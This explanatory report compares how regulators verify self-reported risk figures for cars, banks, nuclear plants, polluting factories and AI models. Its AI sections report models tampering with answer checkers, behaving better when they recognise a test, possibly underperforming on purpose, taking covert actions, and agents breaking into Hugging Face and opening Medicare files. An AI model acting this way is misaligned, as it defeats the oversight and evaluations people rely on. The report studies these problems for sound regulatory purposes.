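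Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, a report for the ICCT, analysed meter data from about 8 million cars:

| Year of registration | Gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

A gap of 401 percent means the cars emitted about five times their official value. The figures for 2023 are less certain than the earlier ones because the meter data covered only 13 to 16 percent of the cars registered that year.

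Carmakers build the meters and pass on much of the data, so an independent comparison is useful. Díaz and colleagues compared the meters with fuel records that drivers had entered on a German website, Spritmonitor.de. For petrol and diesel cars, the drivers' records showed a smaller gap, 11 to 12 percent, which was also rising. People who log every tank may drive more economically than most, which could explain the difference. If carmakers had rigged the meters to make their cars look more efficient, the meters would be more likely to show a smaller gap than the drivers' records.

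The gap for petrol and diesel cars was once much larger. Earlier ICCT studies found that under the EU's previous laboratory test, it grew from 4 percent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 percent for those registered in 2016. Carmakers probably got better at designing cars for the test and using the leeway in its rules, neither of which required a defeat device. The WLTP sharply reduced the gap, but it has been growing again since.

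The gap for plug-in hybrids has a simpler cause. These cars have a battery that owners can charge from the mains and an engine for longer trips, so the official value depends on how much of the driving is electric. Regulators assume a share, called the utility factor, which rises with the car's electric range. In simplified form,

official emissions = (1 − utility factor) × emissions with the engine running

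A plug-in hybrid that emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol and has a utility factor of 85 percent gets an official value of 0.15 × 160 = 24 grams. If the owner rarely charges it and drives only a quarter of the distance on electricity, it emits 0.75 × 160 = 120 grams, five times as much. The maker has followed the rules, and the laboratory may have measured the engine perfectly. The error comes from the regulator's assumption about drivers, so repeating the laboratory test would not reveal it.

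In September 2026, the European Environment Agency published the data for cars registered in 2024. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by Transport & Environment (T&E), reports that plug-in hybrids registered that year emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in official tests, based on about 220,000 cars. By T&E's calculation, they emitted only 14 percent less on the road than conventional cars, which averaged 169 grams. T&E campaigns for electric cars and against the carmakers' position on this rule, but its figures for cars registered in 2023, 138 grams on the road and 28 in tests, fit the ICCT's estimate.

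The official value still applies in law, so a car that emits 145 grams counts as 24 towards its maker's emissions target, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. Across all new cars, official emissions fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, whereas Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Nearly all of the fall on the road came from sales of electric cars, without which it was about 1 percent.

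The EU began correcting the utility factor in 2025 and planned a stricter correction next. On 28 November 2026 the Commission proposed delaying that step until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Le Journal de l'Automobile's *Émissions de CO2* (2026). In the same announcement, the Commission acknowledged that the official values for plug-in hybrids don't match the data it collects, so until 2030 the rule for those cars would contain an error that the EU has measured unusually well. The Commission argued that the delay would give makers time to invest in cars with longer electric ranges. From 2030 it would update the factor regularly from real driving data.

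### Government tests of AI models

As of late 2026, none of the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States requires a general-purpose AI model to pass a government test before release. Government bodies do test models, but mostly when the developer lets them, and they have no agreed test procedure to repeat.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, has the longest record. In 2024, it and its American counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested two models before their release. One was o1, from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The institutes reported in December 2024 that o1 had solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they had tested on them. This is a fair comparison between models, but it didn't check OpenAI's own figures, which came from a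 different set of challenges.

Both bodies had deeper access in 2025, as OpenAI described that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. The British institute examined the safeguards against using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. It had unpublished details from OpenAI and versions of the models with some protections removed, and it reported more than a dozen weaknesses. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and combined two security flaws into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The tests made the products safer by identifying problems to fix, but they didn't produce a second estimate of the risk to compare with OpenAI's.

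CAISI can test some models without asking the developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its models, and CAISI downloaded them for an evaluation in September 2025 and ran the models on its own computers. It compared them with American models on 19 tests, and the main comparison was again with rival products. But if anyone can download a model, an outsider could repeat the developer's tests at any time and publish any difference in the results.

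The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait for access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. By May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the model without obtaining it. Only the British institute had been able to test it directly at that point, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission one of its cybersecurity models unprompted.

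ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026, according to Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5 et GPT‑6* (2026). That day a Commission spokesman confirmed that the agency was also testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and said that it had received Astra earlier. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners three months before, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). In the remarks quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), the spokesman didn't say whether ENISA could switch off the models' safeguards. A test with the safeguards on mainly measures how well they block requests, rather than what the model can do without them.

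The announcement included no test results and no comparison with the developers' figures. By October, ENISA was also testing how well models from the French company Mistral could find, repair and exploit security flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). In November, Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reported that ENISA was still evaluating the effect of AI and had not yet included it in its rating of the cyber threat to the EU.

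Governments have good reasons to use their own tests. The British institute may know about attacks that a company doesn't, and a secret test is harder to prepare for. But if a developer reports a score of 40 percent on its own challenges and an institute gets 60 percent on different ones, nobody can tell whether the developer made a mistake or the institute's challenges were easier. To check the reported figure, the institute would first have to repeat the developer's test with the same model version, tools and number of attempts. It could then change one condition at a time. Car regulators learned to do both, but they had a published procedure to start from.

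### One model, several scores

The test procedure can matter more for an AI model than for a car. Evaluators usually run a model inside a harness, software that passes it the task, gives it tools and manages what it can remember. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its launch. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

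Both scores are valid. The foundation uses the lower one to compare companies' models because the standard harness treats them all alike. For a risk estimate, the higher score is usually the better guide to what the model can do, because a criminal would use whatever software worked best. If a regulator required extra safeguards for scores above 80 percent but let the developer choose the harness, that choice could determine whether the rule applied.

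Scoring rules can make a similar difference. METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and didn't regard the results as robust.

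To see why the counting matters, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It succeeds without cheating in 45, fails without cheating in 35 and cheats in 20, for example by tampering with the program that checks the answer.

| How the evaluator counts cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 45 / 100 = 45% | Below 8 hours |
| Leaves it out | 45 / 80 = 56% | Above 8 hours |
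| As success | 65 / 100 = 65% | Further above 8 hours |

Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting it as success could overstate its ability, because the trick may work only in the test. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, which seems unlikely. A developer could defend any of the three choices, so a regulator needs to see the number of cheating attempts as well as the final figure.

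Regulators could fix the test procedure in advance, as they did for cars. This would let them compare developers, but developers would also know exactly what to prepare for. Under the EU's old laboratory test for cars, which had a fixed procedure, the gap between laboratory and road results grew ninefold in 15 years.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can have the same effect as Volkswagen's software. If a model behaves well when it recognises a test and worse otherwise, the developer will report accurate test results that don't show how the model behaves in ordinary use. The model could also hide dangerous abilities by deliberately doing worse on tests for them. As mentioned earlier, METR had this concern about Anthropic's tests for misalignment.

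*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Given one random record of each kind, a model that guesses would rate the test record as the likelier test half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 83 percent of the time, and the human comparison group 92 percent. Companies have released much more capable models since, so the 83 percent figure is probably too low for current ones.

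A model that can tell when it is being tested if someone asks may not consider this unprompted, and may not act on it if it does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was being tested and more common if it believed it was not. At least part of the improvement may therefore have been limited to situations that looked like tests.

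Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a similar finding. When Anthropic weakened the internal signals that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The intervention may have changed more than that one idea, so the increase could partly be a side effect. Still, the two experiments produced similar results using different methods on different companies' models.

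Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device software to recognise the test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This can happen because its training data include many descriptions of AI tests, or because its training tasks resemble the evaluations. If developers reward good behaviour in artificial situations, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those. An honest company could therefore submit a misleading figure without knowing it, and investigators would find no evidence of intent in its emails.

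American emissions law defines a defeat device mostly by its effect. A device counts if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with some exceptions such as protecting the engine. A regulator could similarly ask whether an AI model behaves worse in ordinary use than under test, without having to prove that anyone planned the difference.

The difficulty is measuring how a model behaves in ordinary use. Investigators who suspected Volkswagen could look for the relevant instructions in the engine software, but a neural network has no line of code that determines when it behaves well. The best substitute for a road test is to observe the model doing real work, or to build tests from real tasks so that the model can't easily distinguish them from ordinary use. If a model is sold to the public, outsiders can do some of this through ordinary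 accounts. But they need Anthropic's permission to test a model that the company uses only internally, whereas the West Virginia team could get its cars without asking Volkswagen.

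## Comparing predictions with what happened

A regulator can also check a reported estimate by comparing it with what later happens. This check, called backtesting, requires no access to the firm's model or product. It works best when a firm makes the same kind of prediction often and the outcome soon follows, as with a bank's daily trading losses. It works badly for accidents expected only once in thousands of years, so regulators have had to find other ways to check those estimates.

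### Counting a bank's bad days

A bank that uses its own model of market risk calculates its value at risk every day. This is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1 percent of days. If the figure is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, the day counts as an exception. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in that time.

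A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber zone (yellow in older versions of the rule), and one with ten or more is in the red zone. The bank's capital requirement includes a multiplier that is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and reaches 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

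Banks must count exceptions in two ways and report the larger number. One count uses the bank's actual results. The other uses the results it would have had if it had held the previous evening's positions all day, because a trader who sells in time can hide a bad forecast. Both counts exclude fees, since steady fee income could mask a loss. Any day for which the bank can't produce a figure also counts as an exception.

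The weakness of the test is that luck has a large effect on such small numbers. If the true chance of an exception is p each day, and days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Take a bad model whose losses exceed the forecast on 2 percent of days, twice as often as they should. It has a 0.6 percent chance of no exceptions, and 3.3, 8.3, 14.0 and 17.7 percent chances of one, two, three and four. These add up to 43.9 percent, so the model lands in the green zone almost half the time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities for several error rates:

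| True share of days with an exception | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one accurate model in nine. Raising the cut-off to seven would mean rejecting few accurate models, but supervisors would then accept 37.5 percent of models whose true exception rate is 3 percent. The Committee found no single cut-off that avoids both errors, so it uses an amber zone, where the supervisor asks the bank for more information and raises its capital requirement.

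The first increase, from 1.50 to 1.70, has a rough justification. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2 percent. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss a bank exceeds on 1 percent of days is about 13 percent larger than the loss it exceeds on 2 percent of days, which matches the increase. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution, so the bank might need a larger correction.

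If supervisors waited for 1,000 trading days of data and adjusted the limits to match, the model with a 2 percent rate would land in the green zone only about 10 percent of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank will probably have changed both its model and what it trades.

### Banks that are short of capital

Exceptions also tend to cluster in market downturns, although the formula assumes they are independent. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses data on reported risk and exceptions at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Anyone who looked only at the twelve-year average would have passed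 models that overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the financial crisis.

Begley and colleagues then examined banks whose capital ran low. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, so its losses should still exceed the reported figure on 1 percent of days. After a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, however, it had 1.17 more of these exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the average. The analysis controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. A low estimate immediately reduces the capital a bank must hold, while any exceptions come later.

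An innocent explanation is that banks poorly prepared for the crisis might have lost capital and had many exceptions without trying to understate their risk. To distinguish this from deliberate understatement, the researchers compared banks with four recent exceptions, just below the line between green and yellow, with banks with five, just above it. A bank that has crossed the line has already attracted extra scrutiny and has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below. They may also have had slightly worse models, but the difference seems too large for that to explain all of it.

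A bank can lower its risk estimate without falsifying data, for instance by choosing a different simulation method or including more years of calm market history. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected banks' modelling choices by hand and found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. A reviewer might find each choice defensible on its own and learn only from later losses that the choices together made the estimate too low.

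### Predicted and actual defaults

Loans allow a more powerful backtest because a large bank has thousands of them. Suppose a bank predicts that 1.8 percent of its 50,000 borrowers, or 900, will default within a year. If defaults were independent, the actual number would seldom differ from 900 by more than 60, so a rate of 2.1 percent, or 1,050 defaults, would be clear evidence of error. In practice, a recession pushes many borrowers into default together, so a regulator needs a way to tell whether the extra defaults reflect a biased model or a bad year.

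The introduction of new capital rules in Germany in 2007 provided one. Forty-five banks, mostly large, moved their loans to model-based capital requirements one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years these banks therefore estimated default probabilities for two groups of loans, but the estimates affected their capital requirements for only one group. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the estimates with what happened from 2008 to 2012:

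| | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults on loans where a low estimate saved them capital, while their estimates for other loans were roughly accurate or slightly pessimistic. A recession probably doesn't explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups of loans, and the underestimates persisted after the German economy recovered. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated as safer, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk.

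The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two banks in the same year. Banks whose required capital depended on the estimate put the same firm's chance of default 22 to 29 percent lower than banks whose capital did not. The earlier comparison of American banks also used shared borrowers, but here actual defaults show which estimates were too low. By a rough calculation, if the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

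Banks didn't lower their estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new rules, and the underestimates were largest for loans made after the reform. Most likely, banks used their freedom in building and applying the models, and the models became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them. Supervisors had examined and approved all of these models. The findings don't prove fraud, and Behn and colleagues don't allege it.

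### How many uneventful trials are enough?

Banks have defaults and bad trading days every year, which regulators can compare with the banks' predictions. But if a firm claims that its product almost never fails, there may be no failures to count, and a regulator has to decide how strongly a clean record supports the claim.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. The chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true probability is below p, a tester needs a record so long that a system with failure probability p would have only a 5 percent chance of matching it:

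(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of trials rises to about 46,000.

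The formula also shows how high a risk could be after a run of cases without harm. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe because they have never had a disaster with it. After 100 operations without one, the true risk could still be as high as 3 percent.

If one trial fails, the tester can continue, but now needs about 47,000 trials in total to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. With software, the developer will usually want to fix the fault first. The repaired program is slightly different and may contain a new fault, so strictly the count should start again from zero.

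Trials must also be independent and resemble ordinary use. Asking an AI model the same dangerous question 30,000 times is closer to one trial than to 30,000. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to the format of a harmful request switched leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A long run of refusals in one format would therefore be weak evidence that a model refuses the same request in other formats.

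The required number of trials quickly becomes impractical. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describes a limit often used in civil aviation of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Similar requirements for software prompted the paper. To demonstrate such a rate by testing, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

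A different way to treat the same evidence gives an equally modest answer. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A program that has run for some period without failing, such as a year, has on this evidence alone an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether engineers could support stronger claims by combining tests with other evidence, such as the program's structure, its record of past faults and the quality of the work. They concluded that engineers could, but not claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

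Levy and Perl want to apply the aviation approach to AI. They point out that the main AI laws and frameworks require risk to be acceptable without giving a number, and they propose that a regulator set a maximum failure rate. A developer would then have to test its system on a large sample of slightly altered inputs to show that its failure rate stays below the maximum. Their example is automatic emergency braking in cars, with the aviation limit of one in a billion.

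The first half of this proposal is useful, since nobody can check a claim against a limit that doesn't exist. The second half runs into the same arithmetic. For 99 percent confidence, the statistical inequality they rely on would require about

ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

sampled images. A computer that checked a million images a second would take more than 70,000 years. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one. Their certificate would also leave out deliberate attacks and situations outside the tested range, which are major concerns with general-purpose AI models.

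### Near-misses at nuclear plants

The invented reactor from earlier sections has a reported core damage frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. By the same formula, its operator would need 200,000 reactor-years without an accident to support that figure. The United States has about 100 power reactors, so accumulating that much experience would take about 2,000 years even if all of them were identical.

American power reactors have run for only roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one widely known case of severe core damage at a large plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979. One accident in that time is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true frequency between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 900 a year. The hypothetical operator's estimate of 1 in 67,000 falls within this range, but so would an estimate fifty times higher.

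Including other countries adds data, but its relevance to American plants is open to dispute. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores. That is one core in 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident in about 6,700. An American operator could object that Chernobyl had a very different design and that its own plant has improved since 1979, but a critic could answer that excluding every accident with a special cause will always produce a low frequency. Three of the five cores were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled neighbouring reactors. Some peer-reviewed American models left out events that disable neighbouring reactors together.

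The NRC learns more from its short record by counting near-misses. It started its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, after a review group reported on the use of risk assessments. According to the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, staff search reports from operators and inspectors for events that could have led to core damage. They then calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

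If the invented plant loses its outside power while both backup generators are available, the operator's failure rates for the generators and the staff give a chance of core damage of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator is already out for repair, the chance is 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the chance of core damage is at least 1 in 1 million and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000, so only the second event would be significant. The agency's target is no significant precursors in a year.

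Staff also score faults that never led to an emergency. Suppose an inspector finds that one generator had been broken for 30 days, during which the outside power stayed on. The plant loses power 0.04 times a year, so the chance of losing it during those 30 days was about 0.0033. The broken generator raised the chance of core damage after a power loss from 0.00025 to 0.005, an increase of 0.00475. The fault therefore added 0.0033 × 0.00475, or about 1 in 64,000, to the overall chance of core damage, so it counts as a precursor.

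These events are much more common than accidents and can expose errors in a risk assessment early. In 250 reactor-years at plants like this one, there should be about ten losses of outside power. If there were 25, the assumed frequency would almost certainly be too low. If both generators failed in even one of the ten, an analyst should suspect a shared cause, because this would happen only about one time in 40 if the generators failed independently.

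The program is, as the NRC describes it, a "partial check" on the accident sequences in risk assessments. Each event shows which barriers failed, but the NRC uses a model to estimate the chance that the remaining barriers would have held. If that model overstates how well staff restore power, the NRC will also underestimate how serious a near-miss was. Counting precursors also can't reveal types of accident that have had no warning signs.

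### Forecasters who know nothing

Even with plenty of outcomes, a firm can pass a backtest without knowing anything about its risk. A bank could report a huge value at risk on 49 days out of 50 and zero on the fiftieth. It would then have exceptions only on the fiftieth days when it lost money. If it lost money on half of them, it would have exceptions on exactly 1 percent of all days and would usually land in the green zone.

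A supervisor would notice this trick, and the bank would need a great deal of capital to match the large figures. But economists have proved that some tricks are much harder to catch. Their usual example is a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day. One sensible test is calibration, which requires rain on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance, and likewise for every other value. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather.

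The forecaster keeps a record for each possible forecast. After some time, the records show which values have been too low, because it rained more often than forecast, and which have been too high. Since 0 percent can never be too high and 100 percent can never be too low, there must be either a value that has been about right or two neighbours, say 40 and 41 percent, of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In the second case, the forecaster picks one of the two at random. Rain improves the record for 41 percent if that was the forecast and worsens the record for 40 percent if that was, while a dry day does the opposite. With suitable odds for the random choice, the errors cancel out on average and every record approaches calibration.

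In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to any test that gives a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true odds. He treated the test as a game between the forecaster and the weather. For any odds the weather might follow, a forecaster can almost always pass by stating those odds. A basic theorem of game theory then implies that one randomised strategy passes about as reliably against all possible weather.

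No bank is known to do this, and a risk model that fails a backtest is still likely to be wrong. But the theorems limit what a regulator can conclude from a pass, because a firm may pass either by understanding its risk or by adjusting its figures to satisfy the test. This is another reason to ask how the firm arrived at its number.

A regulator can partly escape the problem by comparing two forecasters. Each time an outcome arrives, it notes the probability that each forecaster had given to that outcome, and it multiplies these probabilities over time. Suppose one analyst says that a bank will have exceptions on 1 percent of days and another says 2 percent. If the bank then has five exceptions in 250 days, the second analyst's forecasts made this record

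(0.02/0.01)⁵ × (0.98/0.99)²⁴⁵ ≈ 2.7

times as likely as the first analyst's did. With nine exceptions the ratio would be about 44. The traffic-light rule would put both results in the amber zone.

An ignorant forecaster can't reliably beat an informed one on this measure. If the informed forecaster knows the true odds, the ratio of the ignorant forecaster's score to the informed one's averages 1, whatever strategy the ignorant one uses. Because the ratio is also never negative, it can reach 20 at most one time in 20. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein used this kind of reasoning in 2008 to show that a simple comparison can identify the informed forecaster, unless the two make nearly the same predictions.

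A regulator has good reason to keep its own model or invite rival estimates, even if its model is cruder than the firm's, because it can then compare how well each predicted what happened. But the comparison only shows which forecast was better, and both may be wrong. It also doesn't make estimates of rare events easier to check. If a firm puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000 and its regulator puts it at 1 in 10,000, it would take about 33,000 years without an accident for the record to favour the firm's estimate by 20 to 1. A single accident would favour the regulator's estimate by 10 to 1.

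### What uneventful use of an AI model shows

When METR agreed in March 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was very low, it relied partly on several weeks of uneventful public use. This is evidence, but the zero-failure bound shows that it establishes little about catastrophes. After 100 days without one, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is 3 per 100 days, or about 11 a year. To support a claim of less than one in 1,000 a year, the model would have to run for 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

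Counting tasks instead of days doesn't help. If people gave the model a billion tasks in those 100 days, the limit is three catastrophes per billion tasks. They will give it another billion in the next 100 days, so the limit is still three catastrophes in 100 days. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, but a new model may have abilities that the old one lacked, and a misaligned model might wait for a better opportunity.

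Uneventful use is much stronger evidence about minor misbehaviour, which should be more common. If a model secretly damaged one programming task in 10,000, a million tasks would include about 100 cases, and somebody would probably notice a few. The number of tasks must still allow for undetected cases. If people notice one case in ten, it takes about 300,000 tasks without a known case, rather than 30,000, to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. Developers rarely know what share of cases they detect.

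Companies discover some incidents only months after they happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks largely by itself) opened files of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. If a reviewer had asked about such incidents in July, OpenAI could honestly have left this one out. For part of August and September, the company knew about the incident but the public record did not yet include it. Anthropic was similarly late to discover its models' attacks on real websites.

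A simple calculation shows how much such delays weaken the evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's agents caused a serious incident last month, and that 80 percent of such incidents take more than a month to surface. If the company has reported nothing, the chance of an incident falls only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

If 95 percent of incidents surfaced within a month, the same lack of reports would lower it to about 5 percent. A regulator should therefore ask when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the company reported it. With enough cases, the regulator could estimate how many recent incidents are still missing from the count. The estimate would still leave out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

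Once an incident is known, an outsider can sometimes work out what happened without relying on the company's summary. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, METR published its own investigation of the agents' behavior and the reasoning behind it. Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which judged predictions, this investigation reconstructed an event.

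Regulators could use such reconstructions much as the NRC uses near-misses. An investigator could record which safeguards failed and which held, and compare this with what the developer had assumed in its risk report. If the developer relied on a monitor to stop agents from leaving their test environment, one escape that the monitor missed would be a reason to revise the estimate. Calculating how close the incident came to a catastrophe would be harder. The NRC can calculate this because it has a model of every plant, with a failure rate for each remaining barrier, and nobody has an equivalent for an AI company.

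## Third-party verifiers and who pays them

A regulator that can't send its own staff to every firm can require firms to hire third-party verifiers to check their figures. A verifier can spend more time on site than an inspector, at little cost to the government. But the firm usually chooses and pays the verifier, so a verifier that reports unfavorable findings may lose the client.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

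The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. For many of them, a private auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and sends a report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards appeared strict, since an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

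Many auditors charged so little that they seemed not to be doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees.

With the board's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories in two regions, left about half of them under the old rules and changed four things for the rest:

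- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

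To set the pay in the second year, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

If an auditor reported 140, the college measured 200 and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −0.6. The researchers averaged the scores and paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The formula is imperfect because a reading that is too high for one pollutant can cancel one that is too low for another. But the most accurate auditors now earned 50 percent more per audit than the least accurate, and the average fee stayed the same.

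Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for dust from the boiler chimney, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The repeat measurements put 59 percent of factories above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit:

| Share of dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
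| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

When the colleges measured the same chimneys, their readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings had. They would have if factories had been cleaning up just enough to pass, so the auditors had probably invented many of their figures. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because writing down a passing figure cost less than taking a measurement.

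Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the readings that auditors reported under the old rules falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80 percent. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new rules, mostly because the dirtiest ones had improved. Those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report, since the board reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

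Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on the new system attracting more honest firms.

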